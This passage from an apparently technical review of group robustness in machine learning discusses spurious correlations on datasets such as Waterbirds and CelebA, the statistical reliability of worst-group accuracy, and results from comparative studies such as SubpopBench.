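Under the additive assumption, the number of combinations needed in training grows far more slowly than the total number as attributes are added. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, for m attributes with d values each, a random sample on the order of md + d log d combinations is probably enough to cover all d^m. They also prove that no method can reliably generalize beyond the combinations that such sums and differences reach.

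### Waterbirds with a perfect correlation

That limit rules out a harder version of Waterbirds, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, leaving two of the four groups empty. The remaining two groups differ in both bird and background, so subtracting one from the other can't separate the two effects. "Waterbird" and "water background" describe the same training images, and nothing in the data shows which one the label refers to.

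Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared this version with the usual 95% correlation. They used backbones from CLIP and from SigLIP 2, a newer model that also learned from images and captions. A linear probe keeps the backbone fixed and trains only a linear classifier on its features. The table gives worst-group accuracies:

| Backbone | Linear probe, 95% correlation | Linear probe, 100% | Control, 100% | Zaazou and Thomas's method, 100% |
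|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ConvNeXt-W | 57.1% | 31.3% | 80.7% | 91.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 24.5% | 71.4% | 91.8% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 | 67.4% | 21.9% | 76.8% | 92.7% |

When background and bird type are perfectly correlated in training, the probes do much worse than guessing on their worst group, so they follow the background more often than the bird in those images. The network may still have learned the bird features. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiment, a network that had seen no minority images still recognised birds on plain grey backgrounds.

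Zaazou and Thomas's method changes the backbone before anyone trains the classifier. It has two stages:

1. Cut out a bird, paste it onto many random backgrounds, and average the features that the original backbone gives these images. This average is the bird's anchor.
2. Paste the bird onto new random backgrounds, and train the backbone to bring the features of each image close to the anchor.

The averaging relies on another additive assumption, that an image's features are roughly a bird part plus a background part. Over K random backgrounds, the background parts average to nearly the same value for every bird, and the variance of the remaining noise shrinks in proportion to 1/K. To test the assumption, Zaazou and Thomas compared the features of a pasted image with the sum of the features of its two parts. The similarity, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP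 2, compared with 0.72 for a similar network trained on ImageNet labels. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because features from these models all point in roughly the same direction, which raises the similarity whether or not the assumption holds.

The control in the table, a backbone trained on the same pasted images with ordinary bird classification, achieves most of the improvement. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, the pasted images alone raise worst-group accuracy from 24.5% to 71.4%, and the anchors add another 20 points. Random backgrounds put some waterbirds on land, so both methods add the missing combinations to the training data.

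Someone therefore has to know in advance that the background is irrelevant, and has to be able to cut out the birds. Cutting them out is manageable, since 50 birds gave results within three points of the full set of about 5,000, provided that each appeared on at least 16 backgrounds. Rough rectangles instead of outlines still gave 82.5%. But nobody can learn from the training data alone that the background is irrelevant. If the labels had meant "water scene" and "land scene", they would have fitted the same training images, and the method would have removed the thing the labels described. The method did severely damage CLIP's zero-shot recognition of some scenes, with accuracy falling from 93% to 0% on classrooms and from 92% to 1% on canyons. It also does not suit CelebA, because nobody can cut out the hair separately from the gender of the face.

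A model can also score high on this version of Waterbirds with poor features. Zaazou and Thomas replaced the anchors with two arbitrary directions, one for all waterbirds and one for all landbirds, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 90.2%. But it was only 11.7% and 7.1% when the model had to distinguish two pairs of similar species in natural photographs. With proper anchors, the method beat the unmodified backbones on these photographs by more than 10 points.

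### Changes inside a group

A group can be present in training and still lack some of its members, as in the versions of Waterbirds and CelebA that Jo and colleagues altered. Group DRO lost about 30 points when blond men wore glasses only at test, and other leading methods did no better:

| Method | Waterbirds, original | Waterbirds, altered | CelebA, original | CelebA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
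| LISA | 89.2% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 60.6% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2% | 89.2% | 80.7% | 50.3% |
| PDE | 90.3% | 84.4% | 91.0% | 56.3% |

PDE had the best original score on CelebA, but its altered score was more than a third lower. The altered score varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 points, but every method in the comparison that did not allow for such changes lost at least 28 points.

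The drops on Waterbirds are smaller and probably understated. Group DRO scored about one point higher on the altered version than on the original, which Jo and colleagues attribute to mislabelled landbirds in the original dataset. The task is also easier than recognising a new kind of bird, because the training set has no seabirds on land but still has seabirds on water. If the groups were defined more finely, with "seabird on land" as one of them, the missing group would be another unseen combination of familiar attributes.

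Jo and colleagues' own method prepares for such changes by moving the features of each training image a short distance in the direction that most increases the loss, then training on the result. The maximum distance is ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the image's group and ε is a setting. The features of the 56 waterbirds on land can therefore move about eight times as far as those of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Unlike reweighting, this gives the classifier new examples to learn from, although they stay close to the old ones. The method performed best on both altered datasets.

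## How reliable is worst-group accuracy as a number?

Many of the methods described so far differ by only one or two percentage points on a group with a few hundred test images, so few that the difference can easily be due to chance. The lowest of several noisy group scores also tends to be too low, and the best of many runs tends to look better than it is. Worst-group accuracy doesn't measure other things a user would want to know, such as how many of a model's "blond" answers are wrong.

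### Sampling error in small groups

If a model's true accuracy on a group is p and the group has n independent test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n),

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side.

| Group | Images | Interval at 90% accuracy | Interval at 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land, test | 642 | ±2.3 points | ±3.8 points |
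| Blond men, test | 180 | ±4.4 points | ±7.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land, validation | 133 | ±5.1 points | ±8.3 points |
| Pneumonia patients from Stanford, test | about 68 | ±7.1 points | ±11.6 points |

According to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a confidence interval of ±2 points at 95% accuracy requires 480 test cases, and ±1 point requires 1,840. CelebA's smallest test group is too small for either. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, led group DRO on CelebA by about 2.5 points, a difference of four or five photographs if blond men were the worst group for both methods.

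The CelebA intervals are probably still too narrow. CelebA has about 20 pictures per person, so the 180 images may show far fewer than 180 men, and a model that misclassifies one picture of a man is likely to misclassify the others. *Performance metrics in machine learning* recommends resampling people instead of individual measurements when each person is measured more than once. In its constructed example with ten participants, accuracy was 85.7% over all measurements but 69.1% when each participant counted equally.

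The simple formula also fails for very small groups with extreme scores, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses. If a model gets all ten images in a group right, the formula gives an interval of ±0. The Wilson interval, a better approximation, runs from 72% to 100%.

Published tables usually report the variation between training runs, not the uncertainty from the choice of test images. Yang and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.0 ± 0.2 for last-layer retraining on Waterbirds, where the ±0.2 reflects how much three runs differed on the same test images. If waterbirds on land were the worst group, the standard error from the choice of images would be about 1.2 points, and extra runs would not reduce it.

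### A worst group with a handful of images

The NICO++ results from the same study include odd worst-group scores of 33.3 ± 0.0 for two methods and 25.0 ± 0.0 for another. Each is an average of three runs, so all three must have had the same score. The design calls for 50 test images in each of the 360 groups, but a group of 50 could not have produced these scores, because its accuracy is always a multiple of 2%. Some groups must be smaller, since the test set has 17,483 images instead of the planned 18,000.

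Judging by the other entries, the worst groups probably have about a dozen images or fewer. Fifteen of the 17 entries in the main table match the average of three runs that each scored 25%, 30%, 33.3% or 40%, provided that the figure after the ± is the standard deviation divided by √3. For instance, two runs at 33.3% and one at 25% give 30.6 ± 2.3, which appears three times. Groups of 30 or 40 images would produce many other scores, such as 29% or 36%. With only 12 images, 4 of them classified correctly, the Wilson interval runs from 14% to 61%, and with 1 correct out of 4, it runs from 5% to 70%.

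These tiny groups are also unseen in training, because Yang and colleagues removed every combination with fewer than 75 images from the training set, and a combination with fewer than 50 test images would normally have fallen below that limit. The low NICO++ scores therefore partly reflect the difficulty of generalising to new combinations and partly the noise in very small groups. Last-layer retraining scores three points higher than standard training on this dataset, but that is no evidence that it generalises better.

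### The lowest of several scores is too low

Suppose a model is equally accurate on four groups, with true accuracy a. Each measured accuracy is roughly a + σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a standard normal variable. The lowest measured accuracy is then roughly a plus σ times the lowest of four draws of Z.

For the lowest Z to exceed some value z, all four must exceed it, which has probability [1 − Φ(z)]⁴, where Φ(z) is the probability that one Z is below z. Differentiating gives the density of the lowest Z, 4φ(z)[1 − Φ(z)]³, where φ is the normal density. Its average is

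∫ z · 4φ(z)[1 − Φ(z)]³ dz ≈ −1.03.

The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about a − 1.03σ. If every group has 180 images and a true accuracy of 90%, σ is 2.2 points and the reported minimum averages 87.7%, even though no group is worse than the others. With 642 images per group, it averages 88.8%.

The bias grows with the number of groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a benchmark that creates groups by changing the visual style of images, shows this with a similar model. In a design like NICO++, with 360 groups of 50 images each, a classifier whose true accuracy was 90% on every group would have an expected worst-group accuracy of about 76%.

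The bias nearly disappears when one group has far lower accuracy than the rest, because chance then seldom changes which group comes last. This is usually true of a standard model on Waterbirds. A successful remedy brings the groups closer together, so its score is more biased. Comparisons with standard training may therefore slightly understate how much a remedy helps.

### Coverage of the worst group

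*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, November 2026) shows both a real failure on the worst group and an apparent one caused by taking the minimum across groups. It uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels instead of a single answer. The method scores how implausible a model finds each label, then uses held-out images to choose a threshold so that the set should include the true label 90% of the time. Coverage is the share of test images whose set contains the true label.

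With one threshold for all groups, a standard classifier on CLIP features covered 89% of all Waterbirds test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the data, so its poor coverage lowered overall coverage by only about one point. Using a separate threshold for each group raised coverage of waterbirds on land to 85% without retraining.

Some of the gain came from larger prediction sets. The average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 labels, and with only two classes, a set containing both labels doesn't help identify the bird. Separate thresholds also require knowing or predicting the background. Even so, the choice of threshold mattered much more than the training method. Worst-group coverage varied by up to 36 points across training methods with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

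Worst-group coverage still fell short of the 90% target. It averaged 87.3% over eight combinations of dataset and backbone, while the mean over groups was 90.2%. Octadion and colleagues simulated a procedure that was exactly valid for every group, with the same group sizes. Its expected worst-group coverage was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, close to the observed 86.6% and 88.0%. Most of the remaining shortfall therefore came from reporting a minimum. The worst group was also now determined largely by chance. With a shared threshold, the same group was worst in 85–100% of evaluations of the standard models, but with separate thresholds no group was worst in more than 41%.

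### The best of many runs looks too good

Researchers typically try many settings and keep the run with the best validation score. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings for each method. Suppose all 16 runs had a true accuracy of 90% on waterbirds on land. With 133 validation images, the standard error is 2.6 points, and the highest of 16 independent normal errors averages 1.77 standard errors. The winning run would therefore score 94.6% on validation, on average.

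In practice the runs share the same validation images, so their errors are correlated. A correlation of r multiplies the inflation by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it, from 4.6 points to 2.3.

The chosen run's *test* score is free of this inflation if the test set played no part in the choice, but a worse run may still be chosen. If one run is truly 91% accurate on the group and another 89%, the worse run will score higher on 133 validation images about 29% of the time, assuming independent errors. Small validation groups therefore make a method's final score depend partly on luck, especially if the method has many settings to tune.

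The inflation returns when someone compares many methods on the test set and reports the best. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured its size in another study from November 2026. They gave the language model Gemma 3 12B different prompts (written instructions) instead of training classifiers. Most of the prompts came from programs that search for better wording. They scored each group by balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the group's two classes.

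The gain expected by chance was estimated with the bootstrap, which builds new test sets by drawing examples from the original one with replacement. Each prompt's gain on the original test set was subtracted from its gain on each new one, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and the largest remaining gain in each new set was recorded.

| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxic comments in six languages |
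|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best worst-group gain | 1.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Gain expected by chance | 2.7 points | 1.4 points | 1.9 points |
| How often the worst group stays worst | 47% | 91% | 93% |
| Downward bias of the minimum | 1.3 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |

On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts had a smaller gain than the best of 36 useless prompts would have by chance, on average. For a typical prompt, the worst group stayed worst in only 47% of resamples, because several groups had accuracies close to the lowest. Small group size can't explain this, since every identity group had about 400 comments. On MultiNLI, where one genre was clearly the hardest, the best gain was larger than chance would explain.

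More groups also make real gains harder to detect. Marchenko and Somov divided the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups without changing any predictions. On the undivided test set, 17 of 22 prompts were significantly better than the original, but none was with ten groups.

The minimum can also hide an improvement. In the six-language test, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, initially the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5% and became the new minimum, so the worst-group score rose by 2.4 points, compared with 6.1 for Amharic. Whether the prompt is an improvement depends on whether the aim is to help Amharic speakers or to raise the lowest score.

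These percentages apply to prompted language models and to Marchenko and Somov's own version of the groups, which assigns each comment to one identity. They may differ for trained classifiers, but the selection effects follow from arithmetic and apply to any comparison of noisy minimums.

### Precision, calibration and average accuracy

A perfectly measured worst-group accuracy would still leave out a lot. One omission is precision, which tended to be lower in Yang and colleagues' models with higher worst-group accuracy. A hypothetical pair of models on the CelebA test set shows how large the effect can be:

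| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on non-blond people | 98% | 90% |
| Accuracy on blond women | 85% | 90% |
| Accuracy on blond men | 45% | 90% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 90% |
| Average accuracy | 95.9% | 90% |
| Precision for "blond" | 86% | 58% |

Model B correctly labels 205 more blond people than model A, but it also mislabels about 1,400 more non-blond people as blond, because the non-blond class is much larger.

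Yang and colleagues seem to overstate this trade-off when they call it fundamental. It is hard to avoid if a method only makes the model answer "blond" more readily, but a model that was better at telling blond from brown hair could improve on both measures. The trade-off should also be weaker when the classes are about equally common.

The choice of groups can also hide a drop in recall. The usual CivilComments metric treats toxic and non-toxic comments about the same identity as separate groups. One of Marchenko and Somov's prompts raised accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people by 22 points, but recall on the toxic ones fell from 82.4% to 60.8%, so balanced accuracy for that identity hardly changed (67.7% to 67.9%).

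A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. Expected calibration error measures the average mismatch. Yang and colleagues describe this error as another trade-off because it correlates negatively with worst-group accuracy. But lower calibration error is better, so a negative correlation would mean that calibration and worst-group accuracy improve together, which leaves the direction of the effect they describe unclear.

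Calibration is also hard to compare across groups. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes how the usual estimate of calibration error depends strongly on sample size, so two equally well-calibrated groups can get different scores if one is smaller. Sutariya and Petersen use a corrected estimate. In a test on MIMIC-CXR, they also found that a model's specificity for "No Finding", the share of patients with a finding whom it correctly did not clear, differed significantly between racial groups, while AUC did not. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but the same cut-off had different effects.

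The loss in average accuracy is much easier to measure than the gain on the worst group. CelebA has 19,962 test images, so an average accuracy of 95% has a confidence interval of about ±0.3 points. A one-point loss in average accuracy is therefore clear, but a four-point gain on blond men may be noise. How much the loss matters depends on how common each group will be when people use the model.

### Measures between the average and the minimum

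Several measures emphasise weak groups without depending on just one. *Stylized Meta-Album* uses the mean of the three lowest group accuracies. Marchenko and Somov tried the mean of the lowest quarter of groups and a "softmin", a smooth average that gives more weight to low scores:

−τ log[(1/K) Σ_g exp(−A_g/τ)].

Here A_g is the accuracy on group g, K is the number of groups, and τ controls the smoothing. As τ approaches zero, the result approaches the minimum. They set τ to 0.1 and usually moved each group's score towards the mean before applying the formula, to reduce noise.

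Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, define δ-worst accuracy as the lowest average accuracy over a limited range of group proportions:

min over g of Σ_i g_i A_i, with D(g, r) ≤ δ.

The group proportions g may differ from a chosen reference r by at most δ, as measured by D. One simple choice of D is the total share that moves between groups. If the reference is equal proportions, δ = 0 gives the unweighted mean of the group accuracies, and a large enough δ gives worst-group accuracy.

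For four groups with accuracies of 95%, 90%, 85% and 70%, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean over groups | 85.0% |
| δ-worst accuracy, up to 10% of the data moves | 82.5% |
| Mean of the lowest three | 81.7% |
| Softmin, τ = 0.1, no adjustment towards the mean | 80.2% |
| δ-worst accuracy, up to 25% of the data moves | 78.8% |
| Mean of the lowest quarter | 70.0% |
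| Worst-group accuracy | 70.0% |

δ-worst accuracy has the clearest interpretation, since a hospital may be able to say how far its mix of patients could plausibly change. The mean of the lowest quarter is no help on Waterbirds or CelebA, where a quarter of the groups is one group.

Smoother measures than the minimum, such as the softmin, are less noisy, but partly because they measure something else. Marchenko and Somov split each test set in half many times and checked whether differences that stood out in one half had the same sign in the other. On CivilComments, 60% of such differences in the minimum kept their sign, compared with 87–89% for the softmin. But the softmin also ranked the prompts almost exactly as the plain mean did, so it gave little extra weight to weak groups.

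*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024) measures how a trained model's average and worst-group accuracy trade off when its class scores are multiplied by different factors. This scaling makes the model predict one class more often, without retraining. Robust coverage summarises the trade-off in one number. On CelebA, group DRO leads standard training by only about five points in robust coverage, compared with 48 points in the worst-group accuracies that Sagawa and colleagues published. Much of the usual gap on CelebA may therefore come from each model's threshold between "blond" and "not blond".

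### How to report a comparison

Two methods tested on the same images call for a paired comparison. Suppose that method A is right on 590 of 642 waterbirds on land and method B on 577, a difference of 2.0 points. Treating the scores as independent gives an interval of ±3.1 points. But most images are easy or hard for both methods, and only the images on which they disagree matter. If b images are right only under A and c only under B, the interval is

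(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n.

With b = 23 and c = 10, the difference is 2.0 ± 1.7 points, an interval that excludes zero. With b = 43 and c = 30, the difference is the same, but the interval widens to ±2.6 and includes zero. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using the two accuracies alone, so they need to save the individual predictions. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) also warns that checking whether two methods' separate intervals overlap does not test the difference between them.

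The formula works for one fixed group. When the worst group can change, a careful report would follow these steps:

1. **Give the counts.** List the number of test images and correct answers for every group in both validation and test sets, and name the worst group. Set a minimum group size before looking at the results. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox has such a setting, and it calculates Wilson intervals for accuracy.
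2. **Train with several seeds.** Give the variation between runs separately from the sampling error, and say whether the minimum comes before or after averaging. If two groups score 88% and 92% in one run and 92% and 88% in the next, averaging the minimums gives 88%, while taking the minimum of the averages gives 90%.
3. **Bootstrap the difference.** Draw test images with replacement within each group, using the same draw for both methods, and recalculate the difference between their worst-group accuracies. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. For CelebA or medical images, draw people instead of images. Octadion and colleagues also resampled the training seeds, so that their intervals covered both kinds of variation.
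4. **Track the original worst group.** Report the gain on the group that was worst under the baseline as well as the gain in the minimum, and how often the worst group changed between draws.
5. **Account for the search.** State how many methods and settings were compared, and give the best gain expected by chance. For separate tests of many methods or groups, use a correction such as Holm's, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.
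6. **Show the costs.** Report average accuracy, the precision of each class and a calibration measure that allows for group size, all for the same trained models and the same cut-off.

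## Which methods helped in the large comparative studies?

To rank methods fairly, researchers need to run them on the same data, with the same backbone and similar tuning. Papers that introduce a new method often don't do this. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), for example, compares its method with 15 others but takes their scores from the original papers wherever possible. Its method adapts a vision transformer, while Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO scores came from a ResNet-50, so the backbone may explain part of any difference in scores.

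Yang and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison so far, using their SubpopBench software. Simple methods that rebalance the classifier did better on average, but most of that gain came from a few datasets.

### How SubpopBench works

SubpopBench covers 20 methods and 12 datasets. Eleven of these appeared above: six datasets of photographs, two of text and three of chest X-rays. The twelfth is MIMICNotes, where models use notes from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay to predict whether the patient will die. Most image models start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the text models start from BERT, a pretrained language model.

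For each method and dataset, Yang and colleagues followed the same procedure:

1. Draw 16 random combinations of settings and train a model with each.
2. Choose the combination with the best validation score.
3. Train three more models with those settings and different random seeds, and average their test scores.

Running 16 trials for every method on every dataset requires training 3,840 models, and the whole study trained over 10,000. Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't tune them all equally well, because some have more settings to search. On images, standard training has two (learning rate and batch size), while LISA and Just Train Twice have four.

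Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with group labels in both the training and validation sets, in the validation set only, and in neither. Without group labels in the training set, the "group" methods can only use classes. LISA can't select images with different backgrounds, so it becomes plain mixup. The two have identical scores on every dataset and should count as one method here. Three methods that compare features across groups can't run, which leaves 17.

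### The overall ranking

The table gives worst-group accuracy averaged over the 12 datasets. Classifier retraining (CRT) trains a network normally, freezes its features and refits the classifier on class-balanced samples of the training data. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two networks at once. The first is designed to rely heavily on easy shortcuts, and the second gives extra weight to the examples that the first fits poorly.

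| Method | No group labels | Validation labels only | Labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer retraining | 66.2% | 67.2% | 67.8% |
| Classifier retraining (CRT) | 66.1% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Group DRO | 64.5% | 65.6% | 69.6% |
| Resampling | 64.3% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Reweighting | 63.6% | 65.1% | 70.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.1% | 62.6% | 64.2% |
| Mixup | 60.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| LISA | 60.0% | 60.2% | 69.5% |
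| Standard training | 59.9% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| LfF | 52.9% | 54.1% | 55.0% |

Last-layer retraining ranks first without group labels but only eighth of 19 with labels in both sets, where plain reweighting ranks first. The last column is somewhat inflated because, in that setting, Yang and colleagues chose models by their worst-group accuracy on the *test* set, to find the best each method could do. This choice presumably explains why standard training, which doesn't use group labels, gains 1.5 points over the middle column. The larger gains, such as LISA's 9.3 points, must come mostly from the labels.

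### Where the average gain comes from

A method that helps a lot on a few of the 12 datasets and does nothing on the rest can still raise the average. The next table breaks down the gains over standard training without group labels, in percentage points, calculated from the scores on each dataset.

| Method | Average gain | Average gain without CheXpert | Median gain | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
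| Last-layer retraining | 6.3 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 6 of 12 |
| CRT | 6.2 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 9 of 12 |
| Group DRO | 4.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 7 of 12 |
| Resampling | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 8 of 12 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.2 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 7 of 12 |
| Mixup and LISA | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 7 of 12 |
| LfF | −7.0 | −5.1 | −6.3 | 2 of 12 |

Last-layer retraining improves on standard training by 34.1 points on CheXpert, 19.9 on Waterbirds, 16.1 on CelebA and 10.7 on CXRMultisite. On the other eight datasets, it scores an average of 0.6 points lower than standard training. The CheXpert gain is the least impressive of the four, since much of it probably comes from predicting "No Finding" more readily.

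Last-layer retraining's 0.1-point lead over CRT depends entirely on Waterbirds, where it scores 89.0% and CRT scores 76.3%. Without that dataset, CRT would lead 65.1% to 64.2%. Last-layer retraining uses the validation set, which has evenly split backgrounds in Waterbirds, so it benefits even without group labels. CRT uses the training images and doesn't get this benefit. CRT scores higher on eight of the 12 datasets, so it looks like the safer choice when there are no group labels.

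Two columns of the published table, CXRMultisite and Living-17, need correcting. For CXRMultisite, the paper's detailed results are more believable. For Living-17, the published scores match the *average* accuracies in the detailed tables rather than the worst-class accuracies. Standard training has an average accuracy of 27.7% on Living-17 but only 5.7% on the worst class. CRT with class weights raises the average by 5.4 points and the worst-class accuracy by 3.6. Using the detailed figures for both datasets reduces the average lead of last-layer retraining over standard training by about 0.7 points.

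Differences between random seeds are too small to explain a lead of around six points, but the choice of datasets adds more uncertainty. If we treat the 12 datasets as a random sample of those that Yang and colleagues could have used, the standard error is 3.3 points for that lead and 1.6 points for the 1.8-point lead of last-layer retraining over group DRO. The results support rebalancing the classifier when classes are imbalanced, and they are strong evidence against using LfF by default. They don't establish an order among the top five methods.

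### Balancing the features or the classifier

To find out which part of the network needs balanced data, Yang and colleagues trained the features and the final classifier separately. They trained each part in three ways: normally, with balanced sampling, and with extra weight on rare examples. They then averaged the results over the datasets with each main type of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training, in points:

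| Main type of shift | Balanced data for the features | Balanced data for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Unseen attributes | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Standard training seems to learn good enough features for handling spurious correlations and class imbalance, and most of the benefit comes from changing how the classifier uses them. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that group DRO's features were hardly better than standard ones. However, much of the 11.9-point gain probably comes from CheXpert, where CRT gained 32.9 points. CRT gained only 3.0 points on MIMICNotes, the one dataset that Yang and colleagues mark as having class imbalance alone.

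The paper concludes that standard features are insufficient for attribute imbalance, because balancing the features helped and balancing the classifier did not. But the gain was only 1.1 points, and the test was probably unfair to the classifier. The procedure balances groups if their labels are available and classes otherwise, and the paper reports results without group labels by default. MultiNLI's three classes are already almost equally common, so balancing them does not change how rare negation words are.

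Results with group labels point the same way. MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR are the two datasets marked as having attribute imbalance alone. The table gives their worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset | Standard, no labels | Group DRO, no labels | Standard, labels in both | Group DRO, labels in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 76.0% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.9% | 74.4% |

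With the right group labels, group DRO scores 9.2 points higher than standard training on MultiNLI and 5.5 points higher on MIMIC-CXR. Standard training's scores hardly change between the settings with and without group labels, so choosing models on the test set can't explain much of these gains. Yang and colleagues' claim that current methods help only with spurious correlations and class imbalance is therefore too strong. It fits the setting without group labels, where the methods have no information about the imbalance they are supposed to correct.

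### Reruns and published scores

Some methods do much worse in SubpopBench than in the papers that introduced them. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists published scores of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA for Just Train Twice with validation labels. SubpopBench lists 71.0% and 66.0% in the same setting. Its CelebA result has an uncertainty of ±11.9 points over three seeds, so the method seems unstable there.

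Group DRO's scores in SubpopBench's reruns are close to its published scores on three of four datasets: 89.0% compared with a published 88.9% on CelebA, 76.0% with 77.7% on MultiNLI, and 70.6% with 70.0% on CivilComments. On Waterbirds, the rerun reached only 78.6% compared with a published 91.4%, so judging group DRO by that rerun alone would badly underrate it. One possible reason for the gap is that SubpopBench's search space doesn't list the penalty on large parameters, which Sagawa and colleagues had to raise sharply. This can't be the whole explanation, because they reached 86.0% by stopping training early instead of raising the penalty.

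### Several shortcuts at once

SubpopBench considers only one attribute per dataset, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, tested seven methods on data with many more attributes. They built Biased MNIST, in which a model must identify a handwritten digit in one cell of a three-by-three grid. Seven properties correlate with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the shapes in the other cells, the colour of those shapes, and the type and colour of a texture.

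Each property has ten possible values, one for each digit. It matches the digit in 70% of training images but only 10% of test images, which is chance level. A single property predicts the label less reliably than the background does in Waterbirds. But if the seven properties vary independently, at least four of them match the digit in 87% of training images, so a majority vote among them would be right at least that often.

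Shrestha and colleagues also used CelebA and GQA-OOD, a set of questions about photographs, with some answers much rarer than others. They reported the mean accuracy over groups instead of the minimum. Spectral decoupling penalises large network outputs to stop one dominant feature from crowding out the others.

| Method | Uses labels for the cues | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
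| Standard training | No | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Extra weight on small groups | Yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| LfF | No | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

Group DRO gains eight points on CelebA but loses 15 on Biased MNIST. In these Biased MNIST runs, the label-based methods had labels for one property at a time. The trained models relied less on that property but still used the others, much as in UrbanCars.

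Shrestha and colleagues added labels for the properties one by one until the methods had all seven, but every label-based method stayed below standard training. Seven properties with ten values each make at least ten million groups, nearly all of which must be empty. Group DRO can't do much with groups like these, so its failure here is weak evidence of how it would do with, say, 20 well-filled groups.

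Dividing GQA-OOD in different ways gave a similar result. Group DRO scored 46.9% when the groups were common and rare answers, 28.6% with 1,833 groups and 19.4% with 133,328. Its lowest score, 10.8%, came with 115 groups, so the number of groups isn't the only factor. Shrestha and colleagues trained each model only once on CelebA and GQA-OOD, so differences of a point or two on those datasets mean little.

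The network's architecture also affects which cues do harm. The models hardly used the digit's position, with accuracy gaps of 2.2 to 8.7 points between images where the position matched the digit and images where it didn't. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that give the network each pixel's coordinates, the gaps grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that researchers should concentrate on methods that need no labels for the spurious cues. Results from SubpopBench give this advice little support. LfF, one such method, did best on Biased MNIST but has the lowest average in SubpopBench, where its AUC on CheXpert was 0.305, far worse than guessing. LfF also seems hard to tune. With its default setting on CelebA, Shrestha and colleagues got 86% accuracy on the rarest group but low accuracy on the rest, and they couldn't reproduce the published results.

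LfF can still work well on individual datasets. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports that it reached 79.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 64.9% for standard training. SubpopBench reports 75.0% for LfF and 69.1% for standard training on the same dataset. The method assumes that examples are hard because they lack the shortcut. That is plausible for a waterbird in a forest, but an X-ray may be hard because the disease is barely visible or the label is wrong.

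### Do newer comparisons confirm the ranking?

WILDS was an earlier and much smaller comparison, with four methods on five datasets by Yang and colleagues' count. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, cite it among several comparisons in which standard training sometimes matched or beat the methods meant to improve on it. Izmailov and colleagues' results on two WILDS datasets suggest that a single verdict is difficult because the gains vary so much by dataset. Group DRO beat standard training by 19 points on CivilComments but by less than two on the satellite images.

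*VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 methods on seven image datasets under a common protocol. The methods include group DRO, Just Train Twice, LfF and spectral decoupling, but not last-layer retraining or CRT, so the comparison can't confirm or overturn the top of SubpopBench's ranking.

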